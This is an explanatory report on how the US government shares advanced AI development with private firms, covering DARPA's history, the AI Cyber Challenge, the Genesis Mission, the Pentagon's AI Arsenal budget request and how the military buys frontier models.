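# How governments divide advanced AI development between defence agencies and private companies

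## Why governments depend on private companies for advanced AI

Private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use these systems to sort surveillance images, plan operations, write software and defend networks. Governments also fear what the systems could do if an enemy had them, or if they behaved in ways their makers never intended. The United States government paid for the development of nuclear weapons and spy satellites and controlled the results, but it is only one of many customers for AI and has to negotiate with the companies over how the military may use their systems.

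A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write a program and describe a satellite photograph, whereas older systems did a single job. As models improve, one that was at the frontier two years ago probably no longer is. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI.

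During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to make it better at predicting its data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It matters to governments because more compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models, and because compute is very expensive.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, but American official documents now use the word differently. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So Defense Secretary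 Pete Hegseth may have meant only better AI when he asked Congress on 5 December to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

### How the lead passed from the state to companies

The US government paid for much of the early AI research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Department of Defense set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, pays outside teams to attempt risky military research. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for computing research, part of which supported the AI group there. It also funded the AI laboratories at Stanford and at what became Carnegie Mellon University. At first the money came with few conditions. Congress then began requiring direct military relevance, and in the mid-1970s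 DARPA cut its AI funding after disappointing results in areas such as speech recognition.

DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade, partly in response to a Japanese state project to build intelligent computers. The agency wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run a naval battle. These plans relied on general machine intelligence, which researchers did not achieve, and by the end of the decade the agency was cutting AI funding again. Some narrower work was more successful. US forces used a DARPA-backed planning program to schedule transport around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later reckoned that the program alone had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI.

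In two DARPA programmes of the 2000s, by contrast, public money supported an idea until it plainly worked, and a private company then made the product. From 2003 DARPA paid the research institute SRI to build a software assistant that learned from its user. A company spun out of that work made Siri, and Apple bought it in 2010. DARPA also ran prize races for driverless vehicles, and the leader of the Stanford team that won in 2005 went on to start Google's self-driving car project. DARPA intended this division of work. It describes its job as research up to proof of concept, with other organisations taking on implementation and commercialisation.

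For AI, the later, more expensive stage proved decisive. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples). They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their start-up the following year and the London laboratory DeepMind the year after, and Facebook opened its own laboratory. By 2020 OpenAI was training its language model GPT-3 with several hundred thousand times AlexNet's compute, on a machine that Microsoft had built for it. Universities could not pay for that, and DARPA had never set itself up to do so. OpenAI itself started as a non-profit in 2015, but four years later it added a profit-making arm to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computers from private investors.

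The Pentagon had noticed where the expertise now lay. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven to apply commercial image recognition to drone video. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and the software would pick out vehicles, people and buildings for them to check. Google took a contract. When its employees learned of this in early 2018, several thousand signed a letter telling the company to stay out of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. (It dropped that promise in 2025.)

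Maven continued under other contractors, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir, and the project's former chief engineer, Stephen Winchell, has directed DARPA since May 2025. The episode showed that a company's staff could pull it out of a military programme, which no official had planned for, but the Pentagon found replacements and lost little. Replacements would be harder to find for frontier models, because only a handful of firms can train one, whereas many firms could build software to recognise a truck in a video in 2018.

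### Who pays now

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, had $207 billion of capital spending (money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and machines) in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The companies plan to spend another $232 billion before the end of December, which could bring the year's total to $740 billion. That looks like the top of the range. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish investors' site hisse.net, puts their spending through September at $496.7 billion, and adding the planned $232 billion gives about $729 billion.

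Most of the latest quarter's money went on chips and data centres, but the total includes some non-AI spending, such as data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers and Amazon's warehouses. It leaves out salaries, including those of the researchers who design the models. Anthropic and OpenAI, frontier developers outside the four companies, rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft, so part of what Amazon and Microsoft build serves other firms' models.

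DARPA reports that Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and that the President has requested $5.039 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. These sums cover all of the agency's work, from biology to hypersonic flight, and AI is only part of it.

The Pentagon has used the secondary name Department of War since 2025. In the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its 2027 budget, it requests a combined $58.5 billion for AI and command and control, the systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. The largest item by far is $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing. Another $6.8 billion would fit in-house and commercial AI into military systems and office work. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and a network for coordinating strikes would together receive $2.3 billion. Research into new AI techniques would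 get $2.2 billion, and about $1.2 billion would go to smaller items.

That is only a request, and Congress may not fund most of it. The $46 billion belongs to a separate $350 billion package that the administration meant to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation was no longer the route for next year, though he still hoped to find the money by "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senators have drafted a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defence budget, but the items listed in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* include munitions, drones and missile defence,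 not AI computing.

Meanwhile the government is running on a stopgap law that holds spending largely at 2026 levels through 11 December, as the law firm Akin explained in Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). For the computing programme the 2026 level is zero. It had no funding in 2025 or 2026, as Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* pointed out. (The $4.2 billion in that headline is only the part of the $46 billion that appears in the procurement accounts.)

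The table divides the four companies' expected $740 billion by each of the government figures.

| Government spending | Amount | Company spending is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for AI and command and control, 2027 | $58.5 billion | 13 |
| The same request without the AI Arsenal | $12.5 billion | 59 |
| DARPA request, all research, 2027 | $5.04 billion | 147 |
| DARPA budget, all research, 2026 | $4.32 billion | 171 |

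At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend DARPA's annual budget in about two days. The ratios are rough because they compare worldwide commercial construction with military research and software, and because the $46 billion covers several years while the company spending covers one. But no plausible correction would close gaps this large. Even if only half of the $740 billion were for AI, the companies would still spend six times the Pentagon's full request.

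The United States can afford a frontier model of its own. Meta, which trains frontier models, spent $83.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, so $46 billion would buy the Department of War computing on the scale of a serious competitor. But the department would lack the researchers and engineering experience, which are almost entirely inside the companies. Its own plans are based on this assumption, and it relies on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models from American frontier developers.

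A government that leaves the building of AI to the market avoids an enormous bill, but it has no say over when the building slows down. Private funding depends on the patience of investors, who have become nervous. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, and the combined market value of the four companies fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their results, according to Finance.ua. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, PYMNTS reported in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

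### The forms a government can choose from

Governments have six broad ways to organise the work, and they differ in who decides, who pays and who bears the risk.

A government can run its own laboratory, as the United States did at Los Alamos to build the atomic bomb. Officials then decide what to build, and taxpayers pay for all of it, even if it fails.

A government can fund outside research, as DARPA does. The agency chooses the problem and pays for the work, the outside team chooses the method, and the public bears most of the loss if the project fails.

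A government can buy finished models. The developer decides what to build and on what conditions to sell it. Its investors pay for development and lose their money if the model fails, while the government pays only for use. The government's risk is that the supplier withdraws, as Google did from Project Maven, or changes the product.

When governments regulate advanced AI, private developers build and fund it within limits that lawmakers set. They also take on the commercial risk and pay to comply, while the public bears any harm the rules fail to prevent.

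A government can also give companies orders without taking ownership of them. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a firm to put government contracts ahead of its other work. The government pays for what it orders, but the firm risks losing customers whose work is delayed.

Finally, the state can own the developer. It pays the purchase price, appoints the management and takes any profits or losses. Partial ownership reduces the state's costs, its control and its share of profits and losses. When the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chip-maker Intel in 2025, it took on some of the risk but gained very little control.

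In practice, programmes mix these forms. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out the AI Arsenal plan, under which the government would own the core data centres and contractors would own and run some of the rest. Many of the models would still come from private developers.

There are three positions in the political debate over which form should dominate. Supporters of market-led policy want private competition to drive AI development, with few AI-specific rules. Supporters of binding regulation would keep development private but place legal duties on frontier developers, backed by penalties or a power to stop a model. Supporters of state-led development want the government to own, run or direct the work.

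## How US research agencies fund and steer AI work

The US government funds a good deal of AI research but does not train frontier models. DARPA looks for military uses that no company would pay to explore. The Department of Energy is linking its laboratories to AI companies through its Genesis Mission programme, and the Pentagon wants to build its own data centres. In all three cases, private developers supply most of the models.

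### The DARPA method

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It employs a little over 200 people, about 100 of them programme managers, and pays companies, universities and government laboratories to do the research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

A DARPA programme starts with one manager, hired for three to five years. The manager picks a problem, works out what a solution would have to do, and persuades an office director and the head of the agency to pay for an attempt. Outside teams then bid, and the manager can choose whether to have other experts review the bids. Managers at the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds basic research, have much less freedom. They usually inherit a programme and choose projects mainly by the rankings of a review panel.

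The manager sets milestones before the work begins. Teams that miss them can lose their funding, and the manager can move the money to a more promising project. Most projects last three to five years, which is meant to be just long enough to find out whether the idea is feasible.

DARPA describes two main routes by which a successful project can leave the agency. A military service may adopt the technology as a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the service's budget. Or a company may develop it for civilian customers first, and the military buys it later, when competition has made it better and cheaper. Otherwise the programme ends.

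Many DARPA programmes fail, and the agency expects them to. During the Vietnam War it funded a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungle, until a director decided the project was foolish and cancelled it before Congress took notice. In 2020 it closed a rocket-launching contest without a winner. Congress also intervenes sometimes. In 2003 it restricted a DARPA programme that would have searched a huge database for signs of terrorism, after civil liberties groups objected.

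The fixed terms have drawbacks. About a quarter of the managers leave each year, and critics told the Congressional Research Service's analysts that the agency loses institutional knowledge and newcomers repeat old work. Managers also tend to recruit their own successors, often from the same circle of researchers. A manager who has championed a technology for four years may be gone by the time a military service has to decide whether to buy it.

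The method most often fails at that decision. DARPA pays to show that something can work. A military service wants equipment that its own people can maintain and that has already passed security and safety checks, and it plans its budgets years ahead. Neither side wants to pay for the engineering needed to close this gap, which defence officials call the "valley of death". Buyers want more mature technology than research agencies are willing to fund, according to a 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, as summarised in Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015).

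It is hard to say how many DARPA projects fail there. For *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO reviewed 150 completed programmes and found some successes, but it could not calculate a success rate because DARPA had defined and assessed its results inconsistently. The audit is eleven years old, but it is still a reason not to judge the agency by its best-known successes, the internet and stealth aircraft.

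### A worked case: the AI Cyber Challenge

Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA and its civilian counterpart for health research ran a contest to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and water companies depend on such code, and much of it is maintained by only a few volunteers.

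DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams had to publish their systems to collect a prize (DARPA, 2024). Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The frontier developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models and technical support. Each company gave every finalist $50,000 of credits, for a total of about $1 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

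The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs and sent these to the teams' systems. A system usually began by proving that a flaw existed, with an input that made the program crash or misbehave. The traditional method is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to see what breaks. A language model can instead read the code, guess where the weakness is and write an input aimed at it. Most teams combined the two. A model then wrote a repair, and the system rebuilt the program and checked that the crash was gone and everything else still worked. Three teams also let their systems try to repair suspected flaws without first proving them. A good repair earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Slow or inaccurate work reduced a team's score.

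The final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems ran without human intervention. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models. Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, or 68%, up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A repair took 45 minutes on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The security firms Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million for second and third place.

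The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the contest, later put the number at 25, 12 of which the systems had repaired.

DARPA's best-known figure from the contest is a cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. The comparison favours the machines because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a "task", including a proof without a repair or a verdict on whether someone else's warning was correct. The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on models. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws they repaired gives about $8,300 each. This figure is too high, because the teams often repaired the same flaw and some of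 the money went on finding real ones, but it is probably closer to what a software maintainer means by the cost of a fix. It also excludes the cost of two years of engineering.

Some of the repairs were also wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general repair tools running on 2025 models, one of them Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Experts rejected 38% of the Claude Code repairs that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the other tool's. A typical bad repair stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. The more accurate contest systems had error rates of 16% to 21%, which is much lower but still too high for anyone to install the repairs without reviewing them.

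According to the study, Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up largely because its system kept running. Some rival systems probably ran out of disk space while working on one very large program and never recovered. Many of the people who wrote the study were on the winning team, but reliability is not an especially flattering explanation for their win.

About 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. A Theori team leader told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that its system ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and would have worked without its non-AI parts. Only one team used an open model it had adapted itself. DARPA chose the problem, built the test and paid for the engineering around the models. It had no influence over the models themselves and did not need any, because the developers were glad to help with a defensive project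 that cost them little.

DARPA then set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software, with up to $10,000 for each project they helped. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Theori now sells its system commercially. Trail of Bits is working with the health department on medical devices, though it had to build an entirely new system to read their software.

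The companies that run power, water and other infrastructure have been much slower to adopt the tools. Theori had signed up fewer than five. Some did not see how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. The contest systems also ran on clusters of rented computers that cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, a setup that small software teams cannot easily copy.

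In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first withheld it from the public. Former finalists, who are hardly neutral, told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools were similarly effective and far cheaper. They may be right about the price. But a two-year programme to build systems around commercial models risks being overtaken by a new model that can do much of the job alone.

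DARPA's more recent AI programmes mostly concern reliability. Under SABER, DARPA pays teams to attack the AI in battlefield systems to find out how an enemy might fool it. CLARA, which opened to bids in 2026, is meant to combine machine learning with formal logical reasoning so that people can check how a system reached its answer. Companies have some commercial reasons to work on both problems, but few of their customers need software that keeps working while an opposing army tries to deceive it.

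### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, study materials and particles, and run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to connect these laboratories, their computers and their data to AI. The order calls for a "closed-loop" platform, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In a closed loop, a model proposes an experiment, a simulation or an automated laboratory runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one.

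The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the first $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering. In July 2026 it grew to cover more than 15 agencies, which together committed over $5 billion. The Pentagon expects to contribute more than $200 million for fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that, as part of the mission, the Pentagon and the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components.

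The government contributes research money, scientific data, supercomputers and laboratories. Companies contribute models, cloud computing, expertise and a little direct funding, and they are also deeply involved in the research. Large teams applying for one $293 million funding round had to include a company, and more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 team awards, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

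Most of the $2.4 billion pledged to the Genesis Mission comes from chip-makers, although people often describe it as an investment by AI developers. The figure is from a fact sheet that the White House published on 8 October 2026. Nvidia pledged $1 billion and AMD $500 million, according to the breakdown in MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The three frontier developers, OpenAI ($200 million), Anthropic ($150 million) and Google ($150 million), account for about a fifth. Six other firms pledged the remaining $400 million.

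The $2.4 billion consists of what the fact sheet calls "SI for science tools and compute credits", not cash. SI is the administration's new abbreviation for AI of every kind. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* pointed out that the fact sheet gives no delivery period, division among agencies or method of valuation. The missing valuation method matters most, because a company that values credits at its list price can promise $100 million of computing that costs it much less to provide. The scientists who use the credits may also become paying customers when the credits run out. The Energy Department had already announced more than $800 million of partner commitments in July, and the October total may include some of that.

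No general rule settles who owns the results. The executive order provides for standard agreements on data, intellectual property and the sharing of models, according to AI News' *White House Launches Genesis Mission*, so ownership will depend on the contract. Under older law, universities and small firms have generally been able to keep inventions they make with federal money since 1980, while the government gets a free licence to use them. Large companies usually need a waiver from the Energy Department for the same treatment. Congress did not have AI in mind when it made these rules. A model that a company has improved with decades of government data could be worth more than any single invention, but the rules do not clearly cover it.

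### The plan for government-owned computing

Under Genesis, the government borrows computing power from companies. The Pentagon's AI Arsenal, a $46 billion item in its 2027 budget request, would give the government a very large supply of its own.

The biggest part, $29.5 billion, would pay for hardened data centres at several sites and a first fleet of AI chips and supercomputers to go in them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The buildings would meet the security standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The agency that runs the military's networks asked for another $12.3 billion, according to VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*. These two sums and the $4.2 billion of procurement money that Defence Blog found add up to exactly $46 billion, so they are probably the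 whole plan.

Different parts of the department buy their own small clusters of chips. Officials want to replace these with one shared system and negotiate bulk purchases of chips. They also told DefenseScoop that the new centres would support AI across the rest of the federal government.

Owning the computers would end only part of the government's dependence on companies. The Pentagon could run a model on secret data without sending anything to a supplier's data centre, and no cloud company could cut off its access to computing power. But the model would usually still belong to a developer, which would decide whether to supply the next version and on what terms.

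The administration put the money in the separate reconciliation package for two reasons. The Pentagon argued that this would give it more flexibility for large, one-time investments, according to MeriTalk. Republicans could also pass the package without Democratic votes, so Democrats could not hold defence increases "hostage" in return for domestic spending, as the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) put it.

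The House and Senate appropriations committees both criticised funding defence through reconciliation, although Republicans controlled both chambers. The House committee called the method "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee was harsher in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It noted that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, the Pentagon had committed only half of the package's defence money to contracts. It added that stopgap laws keep ordinary programmes going but do not extend reconciliation money.

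Their main example was munitions, for which the administration had requested $43 billion of one-time money to start multi-year contracts. The objection seems to apply to AI computing as well. A data centre building is more or less a one-time purchase, but its chips will be out of date within a few years and its electricity has to be paid for every month. If the Pentagon filled its data centres through a single special law, it would soon have to ask Congress for regular funding anyway.

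For now it has neither kind. With the reconciliation route closed for next year, the AI Arsenal is a plan without a budget.

### Who answers to whom

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, now oversees most of the Pentagon's AI research as Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer. DARPA's director reports to him through a deputy. In 2025 and early 2026, Hegseth also put two newer bodies under Michael. The Chief Digital and AI Office distributes data and AI tools across the department and buys frontier models for it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, pays commercial firms to adapt their products for military trials.

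On paper, Michael can follow a technology from a DARPA experiment to a trial and on to general use. The reorganisation may narrow the valley of death, but he does not control the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and they still decide whether to keep paying for the technology.

Genesis has a separate chain of command. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for it, and his under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs it. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. The Pentagon contributes to Genesis.

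The Super Intelligence Force sits above these departments. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Its name follows the administration's new usage and does not limit it to AI beyond human ability. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

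The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and must report to Trump within 120 days, by around 12 February 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation might do. The force also asked the President's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological threats and control of models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September.

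Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so any pressure it puts on a company has to come from its members' other jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue firms that deceive consumers, and Hegseth can give the Pentagon's business to other companies. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that a task force could do much without Congress's support. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

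Its leaders have nonetheless warned AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" when something goes wrong. Michael is to build a system through which developers would tell the government early about break-ins, hacking and jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. He will be among the first to hear that something has gone wrong with a model, which is awkward because he is also supposed to get the best models into military hands quickly. A military user has good reason to want such warnings, but an official whose success depends on speed is an odd choice to decide how seriously to take them. Reporting is voluntary for now, though the charter proposes that the force examine whether it should become a legal duty.

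## How the US military buys frontier models

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office first bought frontier models as experiments. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes. By May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with eight companies to put models and supporting services on its classified networks. The purchase from OpenAI is the best documented. It began with a vague request in June 2025, and within fifteen months military staff were using ChatGPT in the Maven Smart System.

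### The need and the agreement

The office sought frontier models without first writing a specification. Its notice in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) called for "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both fighting and "enterprise" work, meaning running the department. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* expected "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, such as gathering reports and drafting a plan from them. The office had listed possible uses the year before, including operational planning, intelligence, weapons testing, human resources and legal work, but OpenAI said the actual applications were "yet to be determined".

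Such an open-ended purchase fits badly into an ordinary defence contract, which usually starts from detailed requirements. So the office used an other transaction agreement, a government contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Congress first let DARPA use these agreements for research in 1989, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the two sides negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper". Companies outside the defence industry had told GAO that ordinary contracts took too long, put their intellectual property at risk and required a special accounting system for a single customer.

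The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for software, and in April President Trump ordered the department to prefer them more widely.

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, prototype agreements still usually require a "nontraditional" contractor to play a significant part in the project. A firm of any size qualifies if it has gone a year without a Pentagon contract subject to full cost accounting standards, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, although the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to it through these agreements between 2021 and 2024.

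For an agreement worth $200 million, the head of the contracting office must also find in writing that this kind of deal is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the department must notify Congress's defence committees 30 days in advance. The four agreements of 2025 total $800 million, but the law applies the $500 million threshold to each project, so none of them reached it.

In exchange for speed, the government gives up several checks, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes.

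| Ordinary contract | Other transaction agreement | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes a formal request for bids | It may work from short papers and presentations | Outsiders may not learn what the government asked for |
| Full competition rules apply | Officials hold a competition where "practicable" | Rivals have less assurance of a chance to bid |
| Suppliers follow federal cost accounting standards | The standards do not apply | Officials see less of what the work really costs |
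| Losing bidders can protest to GAO or a federal claims court | Both have limited jurisdiction | Fewer awards get an outside review |
| Standard clauses cover audits, disputes and intellectual property | Officials may change or omit them | Congress has to read each agreement to know what protections it contains |

Ethics and national security rules still apply. An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Government Accountability Office inspect the company's records. A company is exempt if it has given no government body audit access in the previous year, so the newcomers that Congress wanted to attract are the easiest to leave unaudited. The contracting office can also waive the requirement if it tells Congress first.

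### A ceiling is not a payment

The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may pay under the agreement. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling. A month later, it obligated about the same amount to each of the other three developers.

Nine months later, the amount obligated to OpenAI had hardly changed. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, listed it as $2.0 million on 31 March 2026. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar. On this evidence, OpenAI had received at most 1% of the sum reported in headlines, though the database may omit classified payments and the figure excludes later commitments.

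In a much less well-known purchase in October 2025, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training". As Poulson noted, this was about 75% more than the Pentagon had paid under its frontier AI agreement.

Large gaps between contract ceilings and actual spending are common in defence. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but cut the programme back after technical problems and had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025. The sum of $2 million was also not unusual for an AI supplier. Fortune (2024) calculated that the Pentagon awarded roughly $670 million in AI contracts to some 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, an average of about $2 million each.

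### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work. It draws on more than 400 pages of Pentagon records that the news site obtained by suing the government, though officials blacked out large parts of them. The Intercept is not a neutral party, because it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article quotes directly from the records.

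All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI plans, and join tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI.

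The Pentagon may in turn give the companies test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A company that has seen those plans is well placed to win the Pentagon's next contracts, and that advantage may be worth far more to it than $2 million.

The companies must also forecast the dangers of their own future models, so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the developers' past forecasts had offered little evidence. The conflict is real, although developers know the most about their unreleased models. The obvious remedy is to pay someone independent to check the forecasts. But the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems, according to the Brennan Center for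 Justice, a legal research institute. The center also doubts that officials can get enough data on proprietary AI to monitor it properly.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff and help them install and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world. The clause leaves open whether they would help choose targets or order spare parts. The government completely blacked out the amendment's section on "System Oversight". The Google and xAI papers released so far contain no such section, but those companies' classified-network contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September, may contain one.

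### From prototype to classified network

When a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award the same company a production contract without a new competition, if it chose the company competitively for the prototype. If the production contract will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must notify Congress and certify that the contract is essential to critical national security objectives. Michael, who oversees the office that bought the prototypes, is one of the officials who can make that certification. OpenAI said from the start that its project was meant to lead to such a contract.

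The Pentagon simply amended OpenAI's prototype agreement to cover classified networks, and HigherGov still listed the deal as a prototype a month later. The label matters because the law reserves these agreements for research, prototypes and the production that follows from them. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) suggests that Congress could widen the law to help the Pentagon buy commercial products. ChatGPT was a finished, widely used product long before the Pentagon bought it, but it can still qualify as a prototype because the legal definition includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes".

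Projects that stay in the prototype stage for a long time are harder to supervise. Of 18 weapons projects that GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for production, partly so that officials could see the supplier's costs and avoid overpaying. The department does not reliably know how often prototypes lead to production. It reported 48 ordinary production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements in 2023, but GAO found that only seven of them fit that description.

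Before a model can handle government data, security officials have to approve the computer system it runs on. The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by "impact level" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 for classified data, and Level 7 for top secret and other highly sensitive material. A developer that installs its model in a cloud provider's approved data centre can rely on much of the provider's earlier security work. The review covers break-ins and leaks, so a model that gives wrong answers can still pass.

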